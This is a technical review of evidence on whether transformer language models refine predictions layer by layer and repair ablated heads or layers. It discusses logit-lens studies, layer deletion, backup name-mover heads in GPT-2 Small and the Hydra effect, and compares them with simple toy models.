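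The cosines were small, never exceeding 0.05 in size. A cosine of $-0.05$ corresponds to an angle of about 93 degrees, so the update is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and only 0.25 per cent of its squared length lies along the direction that lowers the loss fastest. But random vectors would give far smaller cosines. Belrose and colleagues treated the streams at all positions of a text as one vector with 8,388,608 coordinates. Among 250 random vectors of that length, only 5 per cent of the pairwise cosines were below $-6\times10^{-4}$, while virtually all the measured cosines were.

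This is the best direct evidence for (b) in a language model, but random vectors are a lenient baseline. Each cosine pools every position in a text, so an update that didn't depend on the text could also produce consistently negative cosines, for instance by making common words more likely everywhere. A stricter baseline would pair the gradient from one text with the same layer's update on another. The test also depends on the logit lens, because it applies the final classifier directly to each intermediate stream.

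Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, measured the loss directly. They prompted GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, with 330 English idioms missing their last word, and used the logit lens to read its prediction after each layer. They calculated the loss against the model's final prediction, which bears on (a), and against the idiom's true last word, which bears on (b). The median loss against the true word fell almost monotonically through the model, whether or not the final prediction was correct.

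Even when the model's final answer was wrong, the layers were making the true word more likely. This may not show much refinement specific to the idiom, since any shift of probability from odd tokens to ordinary English words would lower the loss whether the final answer was right or wrong. The median loss can also fall even if individual layers raise the loss on many prompts. Brothers and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, as it comes from one model and one small dataset.

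In other cases the later layers make the answer worse. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models a few example questions with incorrect answers, then a new question. Accuracy measured with the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to the level of random guessing by the final layer. The models still settled on their final output, as (a) predicts. They may not have violated (b) as training defines it, because in a text full of wrong answers the most likely continuation is another wrong answer.

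### Layers that spoil a correct result

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test because each question has one correct answer. Language models represent numbers using sine waves of several frequencies, and Štefánik and colleagues built a probe that decodes a number from this pattern. They applied it to every layer of Llama 3.2 3B while the model did arithmetic, and measured how far the decoded number was from the correct answer. This error fell gradually with depth for all four operations.

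Individual layers did not all contribute to the fall. In division, the fifth layer spoiled a result that the probe had read correctly from the layer before in over 10 per cent of all cases. The probe often found the right answer somewhere inside the model when the output was wrong:

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong outputs for which some layer held the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | none to count |
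| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% |

These shares probably overstate how often the model had solved the problem, because a single correct reading at any layer counts, which gives the probe many chances. Štefánik and colleagues also tested the effect of removing layers from the model. They removed, one at a time, the three layers that spoiled the most results in multiplication and the three that spoiled the most in division. Performance improved in four of the six cases. Removing layer 4 raised accuracy in multiplication from 90.38 to 92.91 per cent, and each of the three removals in division reduced errors by between 27 and 64 per cent. The researchers caution that the probe found very few correct results in the lower layers in absolute terms, which limits how widely the method applies.

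Average error can therefore fall gradually even when particular layers do harm, as the loss expansion allows. The harm fits less well with the idea that later layers reliably correct whatever error they receive. Most of the model comes after layer 5, so if later layers had repaired the damage done there, removing layer 5 would have helped little. In the gap-closing toy model, deleting a layer never improves the answer.

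Numerical distance is also a different measure from the loss used in the rest of this evidence. By distance, a reading of 99 when the answer is 100 is a small error, but the model is trained to predict the exact token, so 99 is wrong for that purpose.

### Changing the stream

To learn whether the model uses what a lens reads, researchers have to alter the stream and observe the effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues did this with two kinds of question, one asking whether a text was positive or negative and the other a multiple-choice exam question with options A to D. They took the stream at a chosen layer from the position just before the model's answer to the sentiment question, then substituted it at the same layer and the corresponding position in a run on the exam question.

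The model still answered with one of the letters after a substitution at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a substitution at a late one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the answer switched at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed the valid options filling the top ranks. The two layers did not match in Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top predictions.

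So the tuned lens does track something the model uses, at least for three of the four models. When the stream in an early layer was replaced with one from the wrong question, later layers still produced the right kind of answer, presumably because attention heads could still read the exam question at earlier positions. This resembles repair, but there may have been little to repair if the early stream did not yet contain the options. Gupta and colleagues also recorded only whether the output was one of the letters A to D, not whether it was correct.

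Belrose and colleagues ran two tests that come closer to (c). In the first, they searched for directions in the stream that strongly affected the tuned lens, replaced the value along each direction with its average, and measured the change in both the lens's prediction and the model's final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. A direction that the remaining layers could fully restore would show that pattern, so this is some evidence against complete repair. But the model has only 24 layers, so few were left to make repairs, and the researchers replaced the value at every position at once, so attention heads could not recover it from elsewhere in the text.

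The second test, on Pythia 160M, changed one position at a time. Belrose and colleagues resampled the ten most influential directions and compared the change in the lens's prediction with the change in the final output. The two changes pointed in more similar directions at later layers, and the tuned lens did somewhat better than the logit lens. But the researchers measured similarity with a type of cosine, which ignores the size of the changes, and repair concerns how large they are. In both toys, the change at the seventh layer after we delete the sixth points the same way as the change at the end, so the cosine is 1. The logit lens shows a change of 0.50 at the seventh layer in both toys. By the end, the change is 0.12 in the gap-closing toy and still 0.50 in the other. Comparing sizes would not help with the tuned lens, because its matrix has already shrunk the gap-closing toy's change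 to 0.12.

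## Do stages of inference support the hypothesis or limit it?

A later layer can repair an ablation by refining the prediction only if it can do some of the ablated layer's work. That is plausible if all the layers work on the same quantity, but less so if one group of layers prepares input for the next, as seems to happen between the stages of an image network. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose four such stages for language models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They cite self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, which they want to reconcile with the finding that some components have specialised jobs.

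### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They call the first stage detokenization, in which the early layers seem to assemble tokens into words and names. Attention in the early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens, and it spreads out with depth. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, because it converts the embedding into the form the rest of the model uses.

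The second stage, feature engineering, runs to about the middle of the model. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in one about a river and one about a robbery. The probes did best on the middle layers. At those layers the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens, so the model apparently represents word meanings before its next-token prediction narrows.

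From about the model's midpoint, logit lens predictions become more confident and approach the final output. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons seem to contribute to the same prediction. Prediction neurons, whose output weights strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, begin to appear here and are most common at about 85 per cent of the model's depth. In a test on GPT-2 XL, probes predicted from these neurons' activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes using several neurons did better than probes using one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

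In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of a small set of tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLP layers produce larger outputs. Lad and colleagues first named this stage "residual sharpening". The NeurIPS version of their paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renames it "residual calibration" and calls the whole account a hypothesis instead of a framework.

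The boundary between the second and third stages is the least secure because it rests partly on the logit lens, which is unreliable at earlier layers. The neuron counts have the same weakness, since they use the model's output matrix to determine what a neuron promotes. A neuron that promoted a token in some earlier form would not be counted. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate, noting that one layer may belong to several stages and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

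### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues proposed the stages partly in response to an experiment on robustness. They either deleted a layer, including both its attention and its MLP, or swapped two adjacent layers, then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model on a million tokens of text. Without any retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions, though that range evidently excludes the first layer.

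| Layer | Effect of deleting it | Effect of swapping it with a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| First | Predictions break down in every model | Predictions break down in every model |
| Middle | Most top predictions survive | Less harm than deletion |
| Last | Benchmark scores generally fall sharply | Predictions break down in some models, but GPT-2 models largely keep theirs |

When the first layer was missing or out of place, the models spread their probability over a large number of tokens instead of concentrating it on one. This fits the idea that the first layer puts the input into the form that all the other layers need.

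Belrose and colleagues had earlier deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on ordinary text. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other, including the last, raised the loss almost imperceptibly. This is hard to reconcile with the fragile last layer in the table, although average loss and benchmark scores measure different things and the models in the table did not all behave alike.

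### Tolerance and compensation

Lad and colleagues suggest that the robustness of the later middle layers may reflect redundancy or a capacity for self-repair. Deletion results alone cannot distinguish these, because the damage to a token's logit is the direct effect minus the self-repair. Deleting a layer with a direct effect of 0.05 and no repair does the same damage as deleting one with a direct effect of 1.00 when later layers restore 0.95. The model compensates for the deletion only in the second case. Neither group of researchers reported direct effects alongside the damage, so a small loss in their results could reflect either case.

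Deleting the last layer of Pythia 6.9B did almost no harm, even though there was no later layer to compensate for its removal. This is a clear case of tolerance, and the model may tolerate the loss of many other layers in the same way.

Agreement on the top prediction is also a coarse measure. If the intact model's top token leads the runner-up by 3 logits, a deletion can cut that lead by 2.9 logits without changing the top prediction. The figure of 72 to 95 per cent is therefore compatible with large unrepaired losses.

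Tolerance of swapping is even less informative, because the order of the layers does not affect the final logit in either toy model. In the gap-closing model this holds even if the layers close different fractions, and in the fixed-increment model it holds because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A swap also leaves both layers in the model, which may be why it did less harm than a deletion.

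Deleting several layers at once could distinguish tolerance from compensation. In the gap-closing toy, deleting any one of the last five layers produces a loss of 0.12, so the five separate losses add up to 0.60. Deleting all five together produces a loss of 1.40, because this also removes the layers that would have compensated for one another. In the fixed-increment toy, the separate losses add up exactly to the joint loss. A joint loss well above the sum would therefore be a sign of compensation.

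*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2025) reports that some common open-weight models can lose up to half their layers with little effect on question answering. This is limited evidence that the deeper layers had little to compensate for, because the block of layers to remove was chosen by looking for similar representations, and the model was then retrained slightly to "heal" the damage. Self-repair has to happen within a single run with fixed weights, but retraining changes the weights of the remaining layers, so it may have replaced some of what the missing layers did.

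### What a staged model could repair

Suppose we divide the ten layers of the gap-closing toy model into two stages. Each of the first five layers closes 30 per cent of the gap between a feature $e$ and 10. Each of the last five layers closes 30 per cent of the gap between the logit $x$ and the value $e$ has reached. In the clean run, the feature ends at 8.32 and the logit at 6.92.

If we delete the first layer, the feature is initially 3.00 too low. The next four layers work on the same feature and reduce the shortfall to 0.72 by the end of the stage. The second stage doesn't restore the feature; it uses the lower value as its target and carries most of the shortfall into the logit. If we delete the fifth layer instead, no remaining layer can restore the feature.

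| Deleted layer | What it adds in the clean run | Share put back, two stages | Share put back, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 to the feature | 76% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.47 to the feature | 51% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.72 to the feature | 0% | 83% |
| 6 | 2.50 to the logit | 76% | 76% |
| 8 | 1.22 to the logit | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.60 to the logit | 0% | 0% |

The share repaired falls steadily with depth in a model with one stage, but in a model with two it falls to zero at the end of the first stage, jumps at the start of the second, and falls to zero again by the end. So if refinement explains repair in a staged model, a layer should be easiest to replace when many layers of the same stage follow it, and hardest to replace at the end of a stage.

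In the two-stage toy model, deleting any one of the ten layers leaves the final logit at 6.32, even though no repair takes place between the stages. A plot of damage against depth would therefore not reveal this lack of repair, and the fairly uniform robustness of the middle layers in language models is compatible with it.

The usual definition of self-repair would also miss repair in the first stage. Layer 1 of the two-stage toy model writes only to the feature, so its direct effect on the logit is zero. Deleting it lowers the logit by 0.60, so the formula gives a self-repair of −0.60. That counts as downstream breakage, even though the neighbouring layers replaced three quarters of what layer 1 had written. Detecting repair in the early layers of a real model would require measuring the features those layers build.

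The fragile first layer fits the staged account well, because no later layer repeats its conversion of the embedding. The deletion experiments are inconclusive about the other boundaries. Testing those requires measuring the shortfall just after a deletion and how it changes over the following layers.

### Following a shortfall from layer to layer

*Is One Layer Enough?* followed the shortfall in this way in six tabular models, which receive a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of further rows. These models learned mainly from synthetic tables and do not predict a next token, so any similarity to language models needs evidence. The researchers skipped, repeated and swapped layers while testing the models on 49 classification datasets, and read a prediction after each layer with a decoder trained for that layer.

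In TabPFN(2.5), skipping an early layer typically reduced performance through to the end of the network. Skipping some deeper layers caused a large immediate drop but left final performance almost unchanged. Recovery in the middle and later layers was especially clear in TabPFN(v2), an older and shallower model in the same series.

Losing an early layer affected two of the six models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, less than the rest. Both process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the layers that the researchers skipped. LimiX-16M, a larger relative of LimiX-2M without the same preprocessing, depended more on its first few layers. The study concludes that the early layers mainly convert the input into a form suited to the later ones. This supports the staged account, because the effect of losing a layer depended on whether another part of the model did the same job. But it isn't repair, because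 the preprocessing comes before the skipped layer and cannot respond to its absence.

Some of the apparent recovery could come from the ceiling on ROC-AUC scores. The researchers also ran six regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, and scored them by root-mean-square error, which has no such ceiling. Performance again recovered after they skipped middle or later layers, so the ceiling is a less likely explanation.

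The measured size of the initial drop may also be too large. Each decoder was trained on the output of its own layer in an intact model. Right after a skipped layer, it receives a stream unlike those in its training and may fail to decode a prediction that is still there. If decoders further on are less affected, performance will seem to recover even though no layer has restored anything. The contrast between early and later layers is probably real, since early losses persisted in the final output, but the amount of repair in the later layers is uncertain.

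The swapping results are a reason to be cautious about applying these findings to language models. Swapping layers did considerably more harm in the tabular models, especially TabPFN(v2), which had recovered most clearly from skipped layers. The study suggests that some of TabPFN(v2)'s layers have adapted to one another, or that swaps are harder to recover from because they disturb two layers at once.

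Repeating layers helped a little in some tabular models and some language models. Applying certain layers of LimiX-16M and TabPFN(v1) twice slightly improved the result. In language models, Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers. Repeating blocks in the second half made the prediction more confident than in the intact model, and repeating those at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth also improved benchmark scores. In the one-stage gap-closing toy, running the sixth layer twice moves the logit from 9.72 to 9.80, closer to its target. In the fixed-increment toy, it takes the logit past the target, to 10.22. The greater confidence is consistent with both toys. The better scores fit gap-closing somewhat better, although a layer that wrote too little the first time would also help when repeated.

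### Do later layers respond to a gap?

The most direct test is to compare what a later layer writes with and without the deletion. Lad and colleagues ran a version of this test by swapping layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. After a swap, the later layer runs before the earlier one, on a residual stream that lacks the earlier layer's contribution. If both layers do the same work, the later layer should write roughly what the earlier one would have written.

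In the first half of both models, when an MLP layer was moved one place earlier, its output resembled the usual output of the layer it replaced more than its own usual output. This is some of the better evidence for claim (c), that a layer's update depends on what remains to be done. In the second half, the moved MLP layers still produced largely their usual outputs, which had almost nothing in common with those of the layers they replaced. Attention layers in the second half became more alike in GPT-2 XL but less alike in Pythia.

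The layers in the third stage, prediction ensembling, may not be interchangeable. If the MLP layers in this stage contribute separately to the prediction, the model could tolerate losing one because the others still promote the same token, without any of them writing more. However, Lad and colleagues compared the outputs by cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude. An MLP layer that compensated by writing 50% more strongly in its usual direction would appear unchanged.

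Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured size as well. They gave Llama 3.1 70B ten maths word problems, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded what every later layer wrote. If $h_l$ is the stream that layer $l$ receives in the clean run and $\bar h_l$ the stream it receives after the skip, their measure is

$$\frac{\lVert F_l(h_l)-F_l(\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert F_l(h_l)\rVert}.$$

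The top line is the length of the layer's response to the deletion. The largest value was taken over all positions and problems so that a layer that responds only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers wrote a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it little, even though layers in both halves mattered about equally for the prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half does "not build further on intermediate representations" from earlier layers. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier positions in the text, the computation at later positions also barely changed, apart from the effect of a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers seem to work almost entirely on the prediction at their own position.

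Logit lens predictions start to approach the final output at about the same depth as this change, so the layers that look most like they are refining a prediction are also the ones that respond least to one another. Csordás and colleagues describe these layers as refining the output distribution through mostly independent computations. This is close to the fixed-increment toy model, which satisfies claims (a) and (b) but does not self-repair.

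This is the best evidence so far that repair by refinement is limited in the second half of a language model, but it does not rule out such repair, because many small responses can add up. In the original gap-closing toy model, deleting a layer makes every later layer write 43 per cent more than in the clean run, an increase this measure would easily detect. If each layer instead closes only 5 per cent of the gap, each later layer writes about 5 per cent more than usual, which would be almost invisible on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet forty such layers together restore 87 per cent of the deleted layer's direct effect.

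Deep models may well work in small steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to the layers of one with 14 billion. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. However, the measure of how strongly a model responds to a skipped layer has no sign, so a strong response after an early skip could be compensation or breakage. Telling these apart would require projecting each response onto the correct token's output direction, $w_t$.

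## What happens when a head or a layer is removed?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, while studying a small grammatical task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", and they were looking for the heads that produce this answer. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time.

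### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Three heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference. They attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name and copy it, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To check whether other heads do the same job, the researchers ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about who received the drink. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

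They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effects in the ablated model, and called the top eight "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same heads and measured what each group wrote before and after the removal. They used zero ablation and a single sentence template, on which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

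| Heads | Direct effect on the logit difference, intact | After ablating the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole model (logit difference) | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The ablation removed a direct effect of 2.52 but lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, so self-repair was 2.24, or 89 per cent of the direct effect. The backup heads supplied about half of this repair, and the other half came from the remaining 133 heads, whose net effect changed from opposing the correct name to supporting it. These include two heads that Wang and colleagues had found writing against the correct name. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct effects had changed, one of these two repeatedly appeared in the top eight. Some of the repair therefore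 seems to come from heads opposing the correct name less, rather than from backup heads taking over.

The model's performance depends on these responses. With the name movers ablated, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the clean run, so they could not respond to the ablation. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Doing the same to the eight heads whose direct effects had changed most lowered it by 1.62.

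Another sign of compensation is that ablating components together causes a much larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone. Ablating the three name movers and eight backups one at a time causes losses that total 0.67, while ablating them all together causes a loss of 1.30. That joint loss is still much less than their combined direct effect of 3.09, so other components must have compensated as well.

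The results within each group are less like the gap-closing toy model, where the joint loss is always larger than the sum of the separate losses. Ablating the three name movers together caused a loss of 0.28, slightly less than their separate total of 0.30. For the eight backups, the joint loss was 0.30 and the separate total was 0.37. These differences are small, but they suggest that the two groups compensate for each other more than the heads within either group do.

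### Do the backups respond to the size of the loss?

If a layer closes a fraction of a gap, its output should grow as the gap grows. Gong and colleagues tested this by scaling down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measuring the length of the backup heads' output vectors. Compared with the clean run, the vectors grew by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 per cent, while the outputs of randomly chosen heads grew by less than 1 per cent. The response is almost exactly proportional to the amount removed, which is consistent with gap-closing, but we would also expect it from a head that opposes the name movers and weakens as they do.

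The backup heads' outputs grew by only 15 per cent in length, but their combined direct effect roughly tripled, so most of the change must be in the outputs' direction. This is plausible for heads that had been copying both names, since a small shift of attention from one name to the other can change the logit difference a lot without making the output much longer.

It is less clear whether the backups respond to a missing prediction in general or to the loss of these three heads in particular. Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head with and without the name movers present, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit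 difference and overall change in the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the name movers, the ranking scored only 0.40.

Ablating other heads did not bring out the same backups, even when it did as much damage as ablating the name movers. This is weaker evidence against general refinement than it appears, because the researchers matched the damage that remained after the model had compensated. The name movers' direct effect was about nine times as large as the damage from losing them, and few other sets of three heads are likely to share that ratio. The shortfall reaching the backups was therefore probably much larger when the name movers were removed than when the matched heads were. Matching the sets by direct effect would be a fairer comparison.

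### Removing whole layers

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 Small had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may contribute to it in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues gave the 32-layer Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts asking for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's own top answer. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. They named this compensation by later layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

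In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention layer at depth 18, and the attention layer at depth 20 then raised the answer's logit more than it had before. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Many MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues describe the evidence from such examples as largely anecdotal, and they tested every layer on the full set of prompts to see how general the effect was.

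The full results confirm that repair is partial on average. A straight line fitted for each attention layer related the layer's direct effect to the compensation that followed its ablation. The slope was below 1 for every layer past the thirteenth, so later layers typically restored less than the ablation had removed. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

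The gap-closing model predicts that repair will be partial and linear in the deleted layer's direct effect. Each later layer closes the same fraction of the gap on every prompt, so deleting a given layer should change the logit by a fixed proportion of that effect.

The attention layer at depth 23 came closest to this prediction, with the straight line accounting for 92 per cent of the variance. However, other attention layers did little to compensate for its removal, and almost all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less. Later attention layers contributed a larger share when the ablated layer was earlier in the model.

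The attention response in the examples was also more concentrated than the model predicts. If every later layer closed part of the gap, we would expect many small increases. Instead, the response of one attention layer increased substantially, and the responses of the others stayed almost the same.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the second removed large parts of the model. To test whether models also compensate for the loss of a single head on text like their training data, Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, and resample-ablated each attention head in turn. For each head, they averaged both its direct effect on the correct next token and the change in that token's logit.

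For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect, but it still fell noticeably, so repair was partial here too. Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, though they used less text for some of these models.

Averages over all tokens include many on which a head does almost nothing, so Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on these tokens, but the amount varied considerably between heads. Selecting these tokens makes the measurements more likely to reflect the head's actual role. It may also make repair look larger than usual, because components that oppose strong predictions have the most to oppose on these tokens.

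Repair varied even more between individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but the points were widely scattered. For the other two, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. One of these, head 14 in layer 20, often had a large direct effect, and the model may have compensated almost completely when it was removed.

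This is far from the fixed proportion that gap-closing predicts. Rushing and Nanda had expected a cleaner relation for single heads than for whole layers, because removing a head disturbs the model less, but they did not find one. Part of the scatter could come from resample ablation, since any single substitute output can be misleading. Refinement could also produce scatter, because the evidence that later layers use may survive an ablation on some tokens but not on others.

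Some results conflict more directly with the toy model. On some tokens, self-repair was far larger than the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose after the removal of a head that was promoting it. Gap-closing can't produce this unless the later layers' target also rises. It could also happen if the head promoted the token directly but caused a later component to oppose it, because ablating the head would remove both effects.

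Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed repair. In this model, a layer's attention heads and its MLP read the same input, so the last layer's MLP cannot respond to changes in its heads' output. The repair must therefore come from the final normalisation. Normalisation can also contribute to repair for earlier heads, so an estimate of refinement's contribution has to exclude it throughout the model. Gong and colleagues did this for the backups in GPT-2 Small by fixing the scale of every normalisation at its value in the clean run. The effect of ablating the backups still grew 81 per cent as much as it had when the scales could change, so normalisation does not explain most of the backups' response.

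### The undone-task signal

Rushing and Nanda propose that a signal that some task is undone stays in the residual stream until a head does the task and marks it as complete. This is a version of claim (c), that a layer's update depends on what remains to be done, but its predictions differ from those of gap-closing.

| | Gap-closing | Undone-task signal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | part of the prediction is missing | the task has no mark of completion |
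| What responds | every later layer, each by some amount | the next head able to do the task |
| How much comes back | a fixed share of the loss | whatever the new head writes |

This account explains overshoot and scatter more easily, because the second head has its own strength on each token, which need not match the first's. It also fits the result in Chinchilla, where a single attention layer took over. It fits GPT-2 Small less well, because eight named backups and many other heads responded there, whereas the simplest version predicts that one head would take over and prevent the others from doing so.

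For the account to hold, several heads must be able to perform the same task. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads copy names on more general text with nothing ablated, so these heads do more than compensate for ablated ones. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads also attend to the correct name in the original task before any ablation, with an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

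Rushing and Nanda add that the name movers come in earlier layers than the backups, as the account requires. This is only roughly true, since the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and the eight backups are spread over layers 9 to 11. Removing the name movers cannot change the output of a backup in layer 9, because its input stays exactly the same. Such a head could still have been listed as a backup, because Wang and colleagues chose heads by the size of their direct effects after the ablation rather than by how much those effects had changed.

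The signal that a name is needed must also be present early enough, which is supported by the experiment in which the backups copied names from the name movers' input. That experiment does not identify what normally restrains the backups, because the intervention also removed any head in between that suppresses names the model already predicts.

The evidence for a completion signal comes from heads that respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda took what a head wrote, multiplied it by a number $a$, and added it to the stream entering that same head. If $h$ is the original stream and $F$ is the head's function, they were measuring

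$$w_t \cdot \big[F(h + a\,F(h)) - F(h)\big],$$

which is the change in the head's direct effect on token $t$. The expression is the same as in the condition for repair, with the head's own output as the deviation. They call a head self-repressing if the change counteracts its original effect.

Their main example is head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium (L21H1). They added one, three and five times the head's output to its input, and its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. This proportional response looks more like closing a gap than like a switch that turns off once a task is complete. Ablating an earlier head that writes the same thing has the opposite effect to adding the output, so a later head with this property should write more after such an ablation.

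This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because no head reads its own output at the same position in a normal run, and L21H1 may respond differently to what other heads write. Adding a large vector to the stream also affects the normalisation before the head, which can weaken everything else the head reads. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the reduction this causes. Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effects grow when they receive their own output, and others that show a mixture of both behaviours. If a later head reinforced what an earlier one wrote, ablating the earlier head would do more damage.

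A more direct test would remove only the part of the name movers' output that raises the correct name's logit. The backups should write more if they respond to a shortfall in the prediction, but their output should not change if they respond to a separate completion signal, which would still be in the residual stream. The test would be inconclusive if the predicted name were the signal.

### Heads that may have no backup

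Rushing and Nanda give several reasons to doubt that iterative inference describes the whole model. One is that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, which they report anecdotally and without measurements. They say the same of previous-token heads, which record the preceding token at each position and which induction heads rely on. They suggest that the model has dedicated heads for these operations because every text needs them.

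Rushing and Nanda's other example is the S-inhibition heads, which belong to the same circuit as the name movers. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads record that the name appeared earlier, and where. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". A replacement would have to run after the information is available and before the name movers use it, which leaves only a few layers. Rushing and Nanda argue that circuits like this are hard to repeat across layers.

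Measurements by Gong and colleagues are consistent with this. Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 1.31, and ablating the circuit's induction heads lowered it by 1.34. Each drop is about half of the original logit difference and nearly five times the drop from ablating the name movers.

Removing a head can cause a large loss even if the model repairs some of the damage, so measuring repair requires a baseline: the loss that would occur without it. For the name movers, the direct effect provides that baseline. These other heads work mainly by changing what later heads do, so their direct effects are a poor estimate of the loss to expect. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their study covers only the repair of direct effects. Holding all later heads at their clean-run outputs would stop them from repairing the damage, but it would also stop the damage from spreading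 through them, so it would not provide a baseline either. A better test would measure whether the information that "John" is a repeated name returns to the residual stream after the ablation.

Later results on induction heads point in the other direction. Gong and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families random token sequences that repeated once. In each model they ablated the four strongest induction heads, then the ten other heads whose effects had grown most after the first ablation. The total damage was 1.9 to 22 times as large as when they chose the ten extra heads at random. In five of the eight models, it was also larger than when the ten were the next strongest induction heads.

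So other heads support induction when the strongest ones are removed. This weakens the claim that induction heads have no backup, but it does not show that the other heads contributed more after the removal. They may have contributed the same amount in the clean run, as layers do in the fixed-increment toy model.

In a separate test, Gong and colleagues measured the harm from holding each head at its clean-run output after an ablation, and compared it with how much the effect of ablating that head had grown. Averaged across three versions of the task, the rank correlation between the two was 0.19 after ablating induction heads, 0.20 after ablating name movers, and only 0.07 after ablating S-inhibition heads. These correlations measure how well growth identifies the heads that carry the repair. The amount of repair could still differ greatly between the groups.

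*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a backup to the entire circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. The study removed the smallest set of connections that reproduced the behaviour well, then repeated the search on the rest of the model. In all four models tested, the second search found no small circuit that could reproduce the behaviour. The study notes that a backup could still be spread across many connections or appear only on other kinds of text.

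This result differs from the one for name movers but does not contradict the refinement account. Removing the name movers leaves in place the earlier heads that detect the repeated name, so later heads can still use that information. Removing a whole circuit may also remove that information, in which case the refinement account predicts no repair.

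## Do layers correct one another when nothing has been removed?

If later layers repair an ablation because they reduce any error that reaches them, they should do the same in the clean run, where earlier layers also make errors. Patrawala and colleagues found something like this in most of the models they examined. Each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, a pattern they call the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism.

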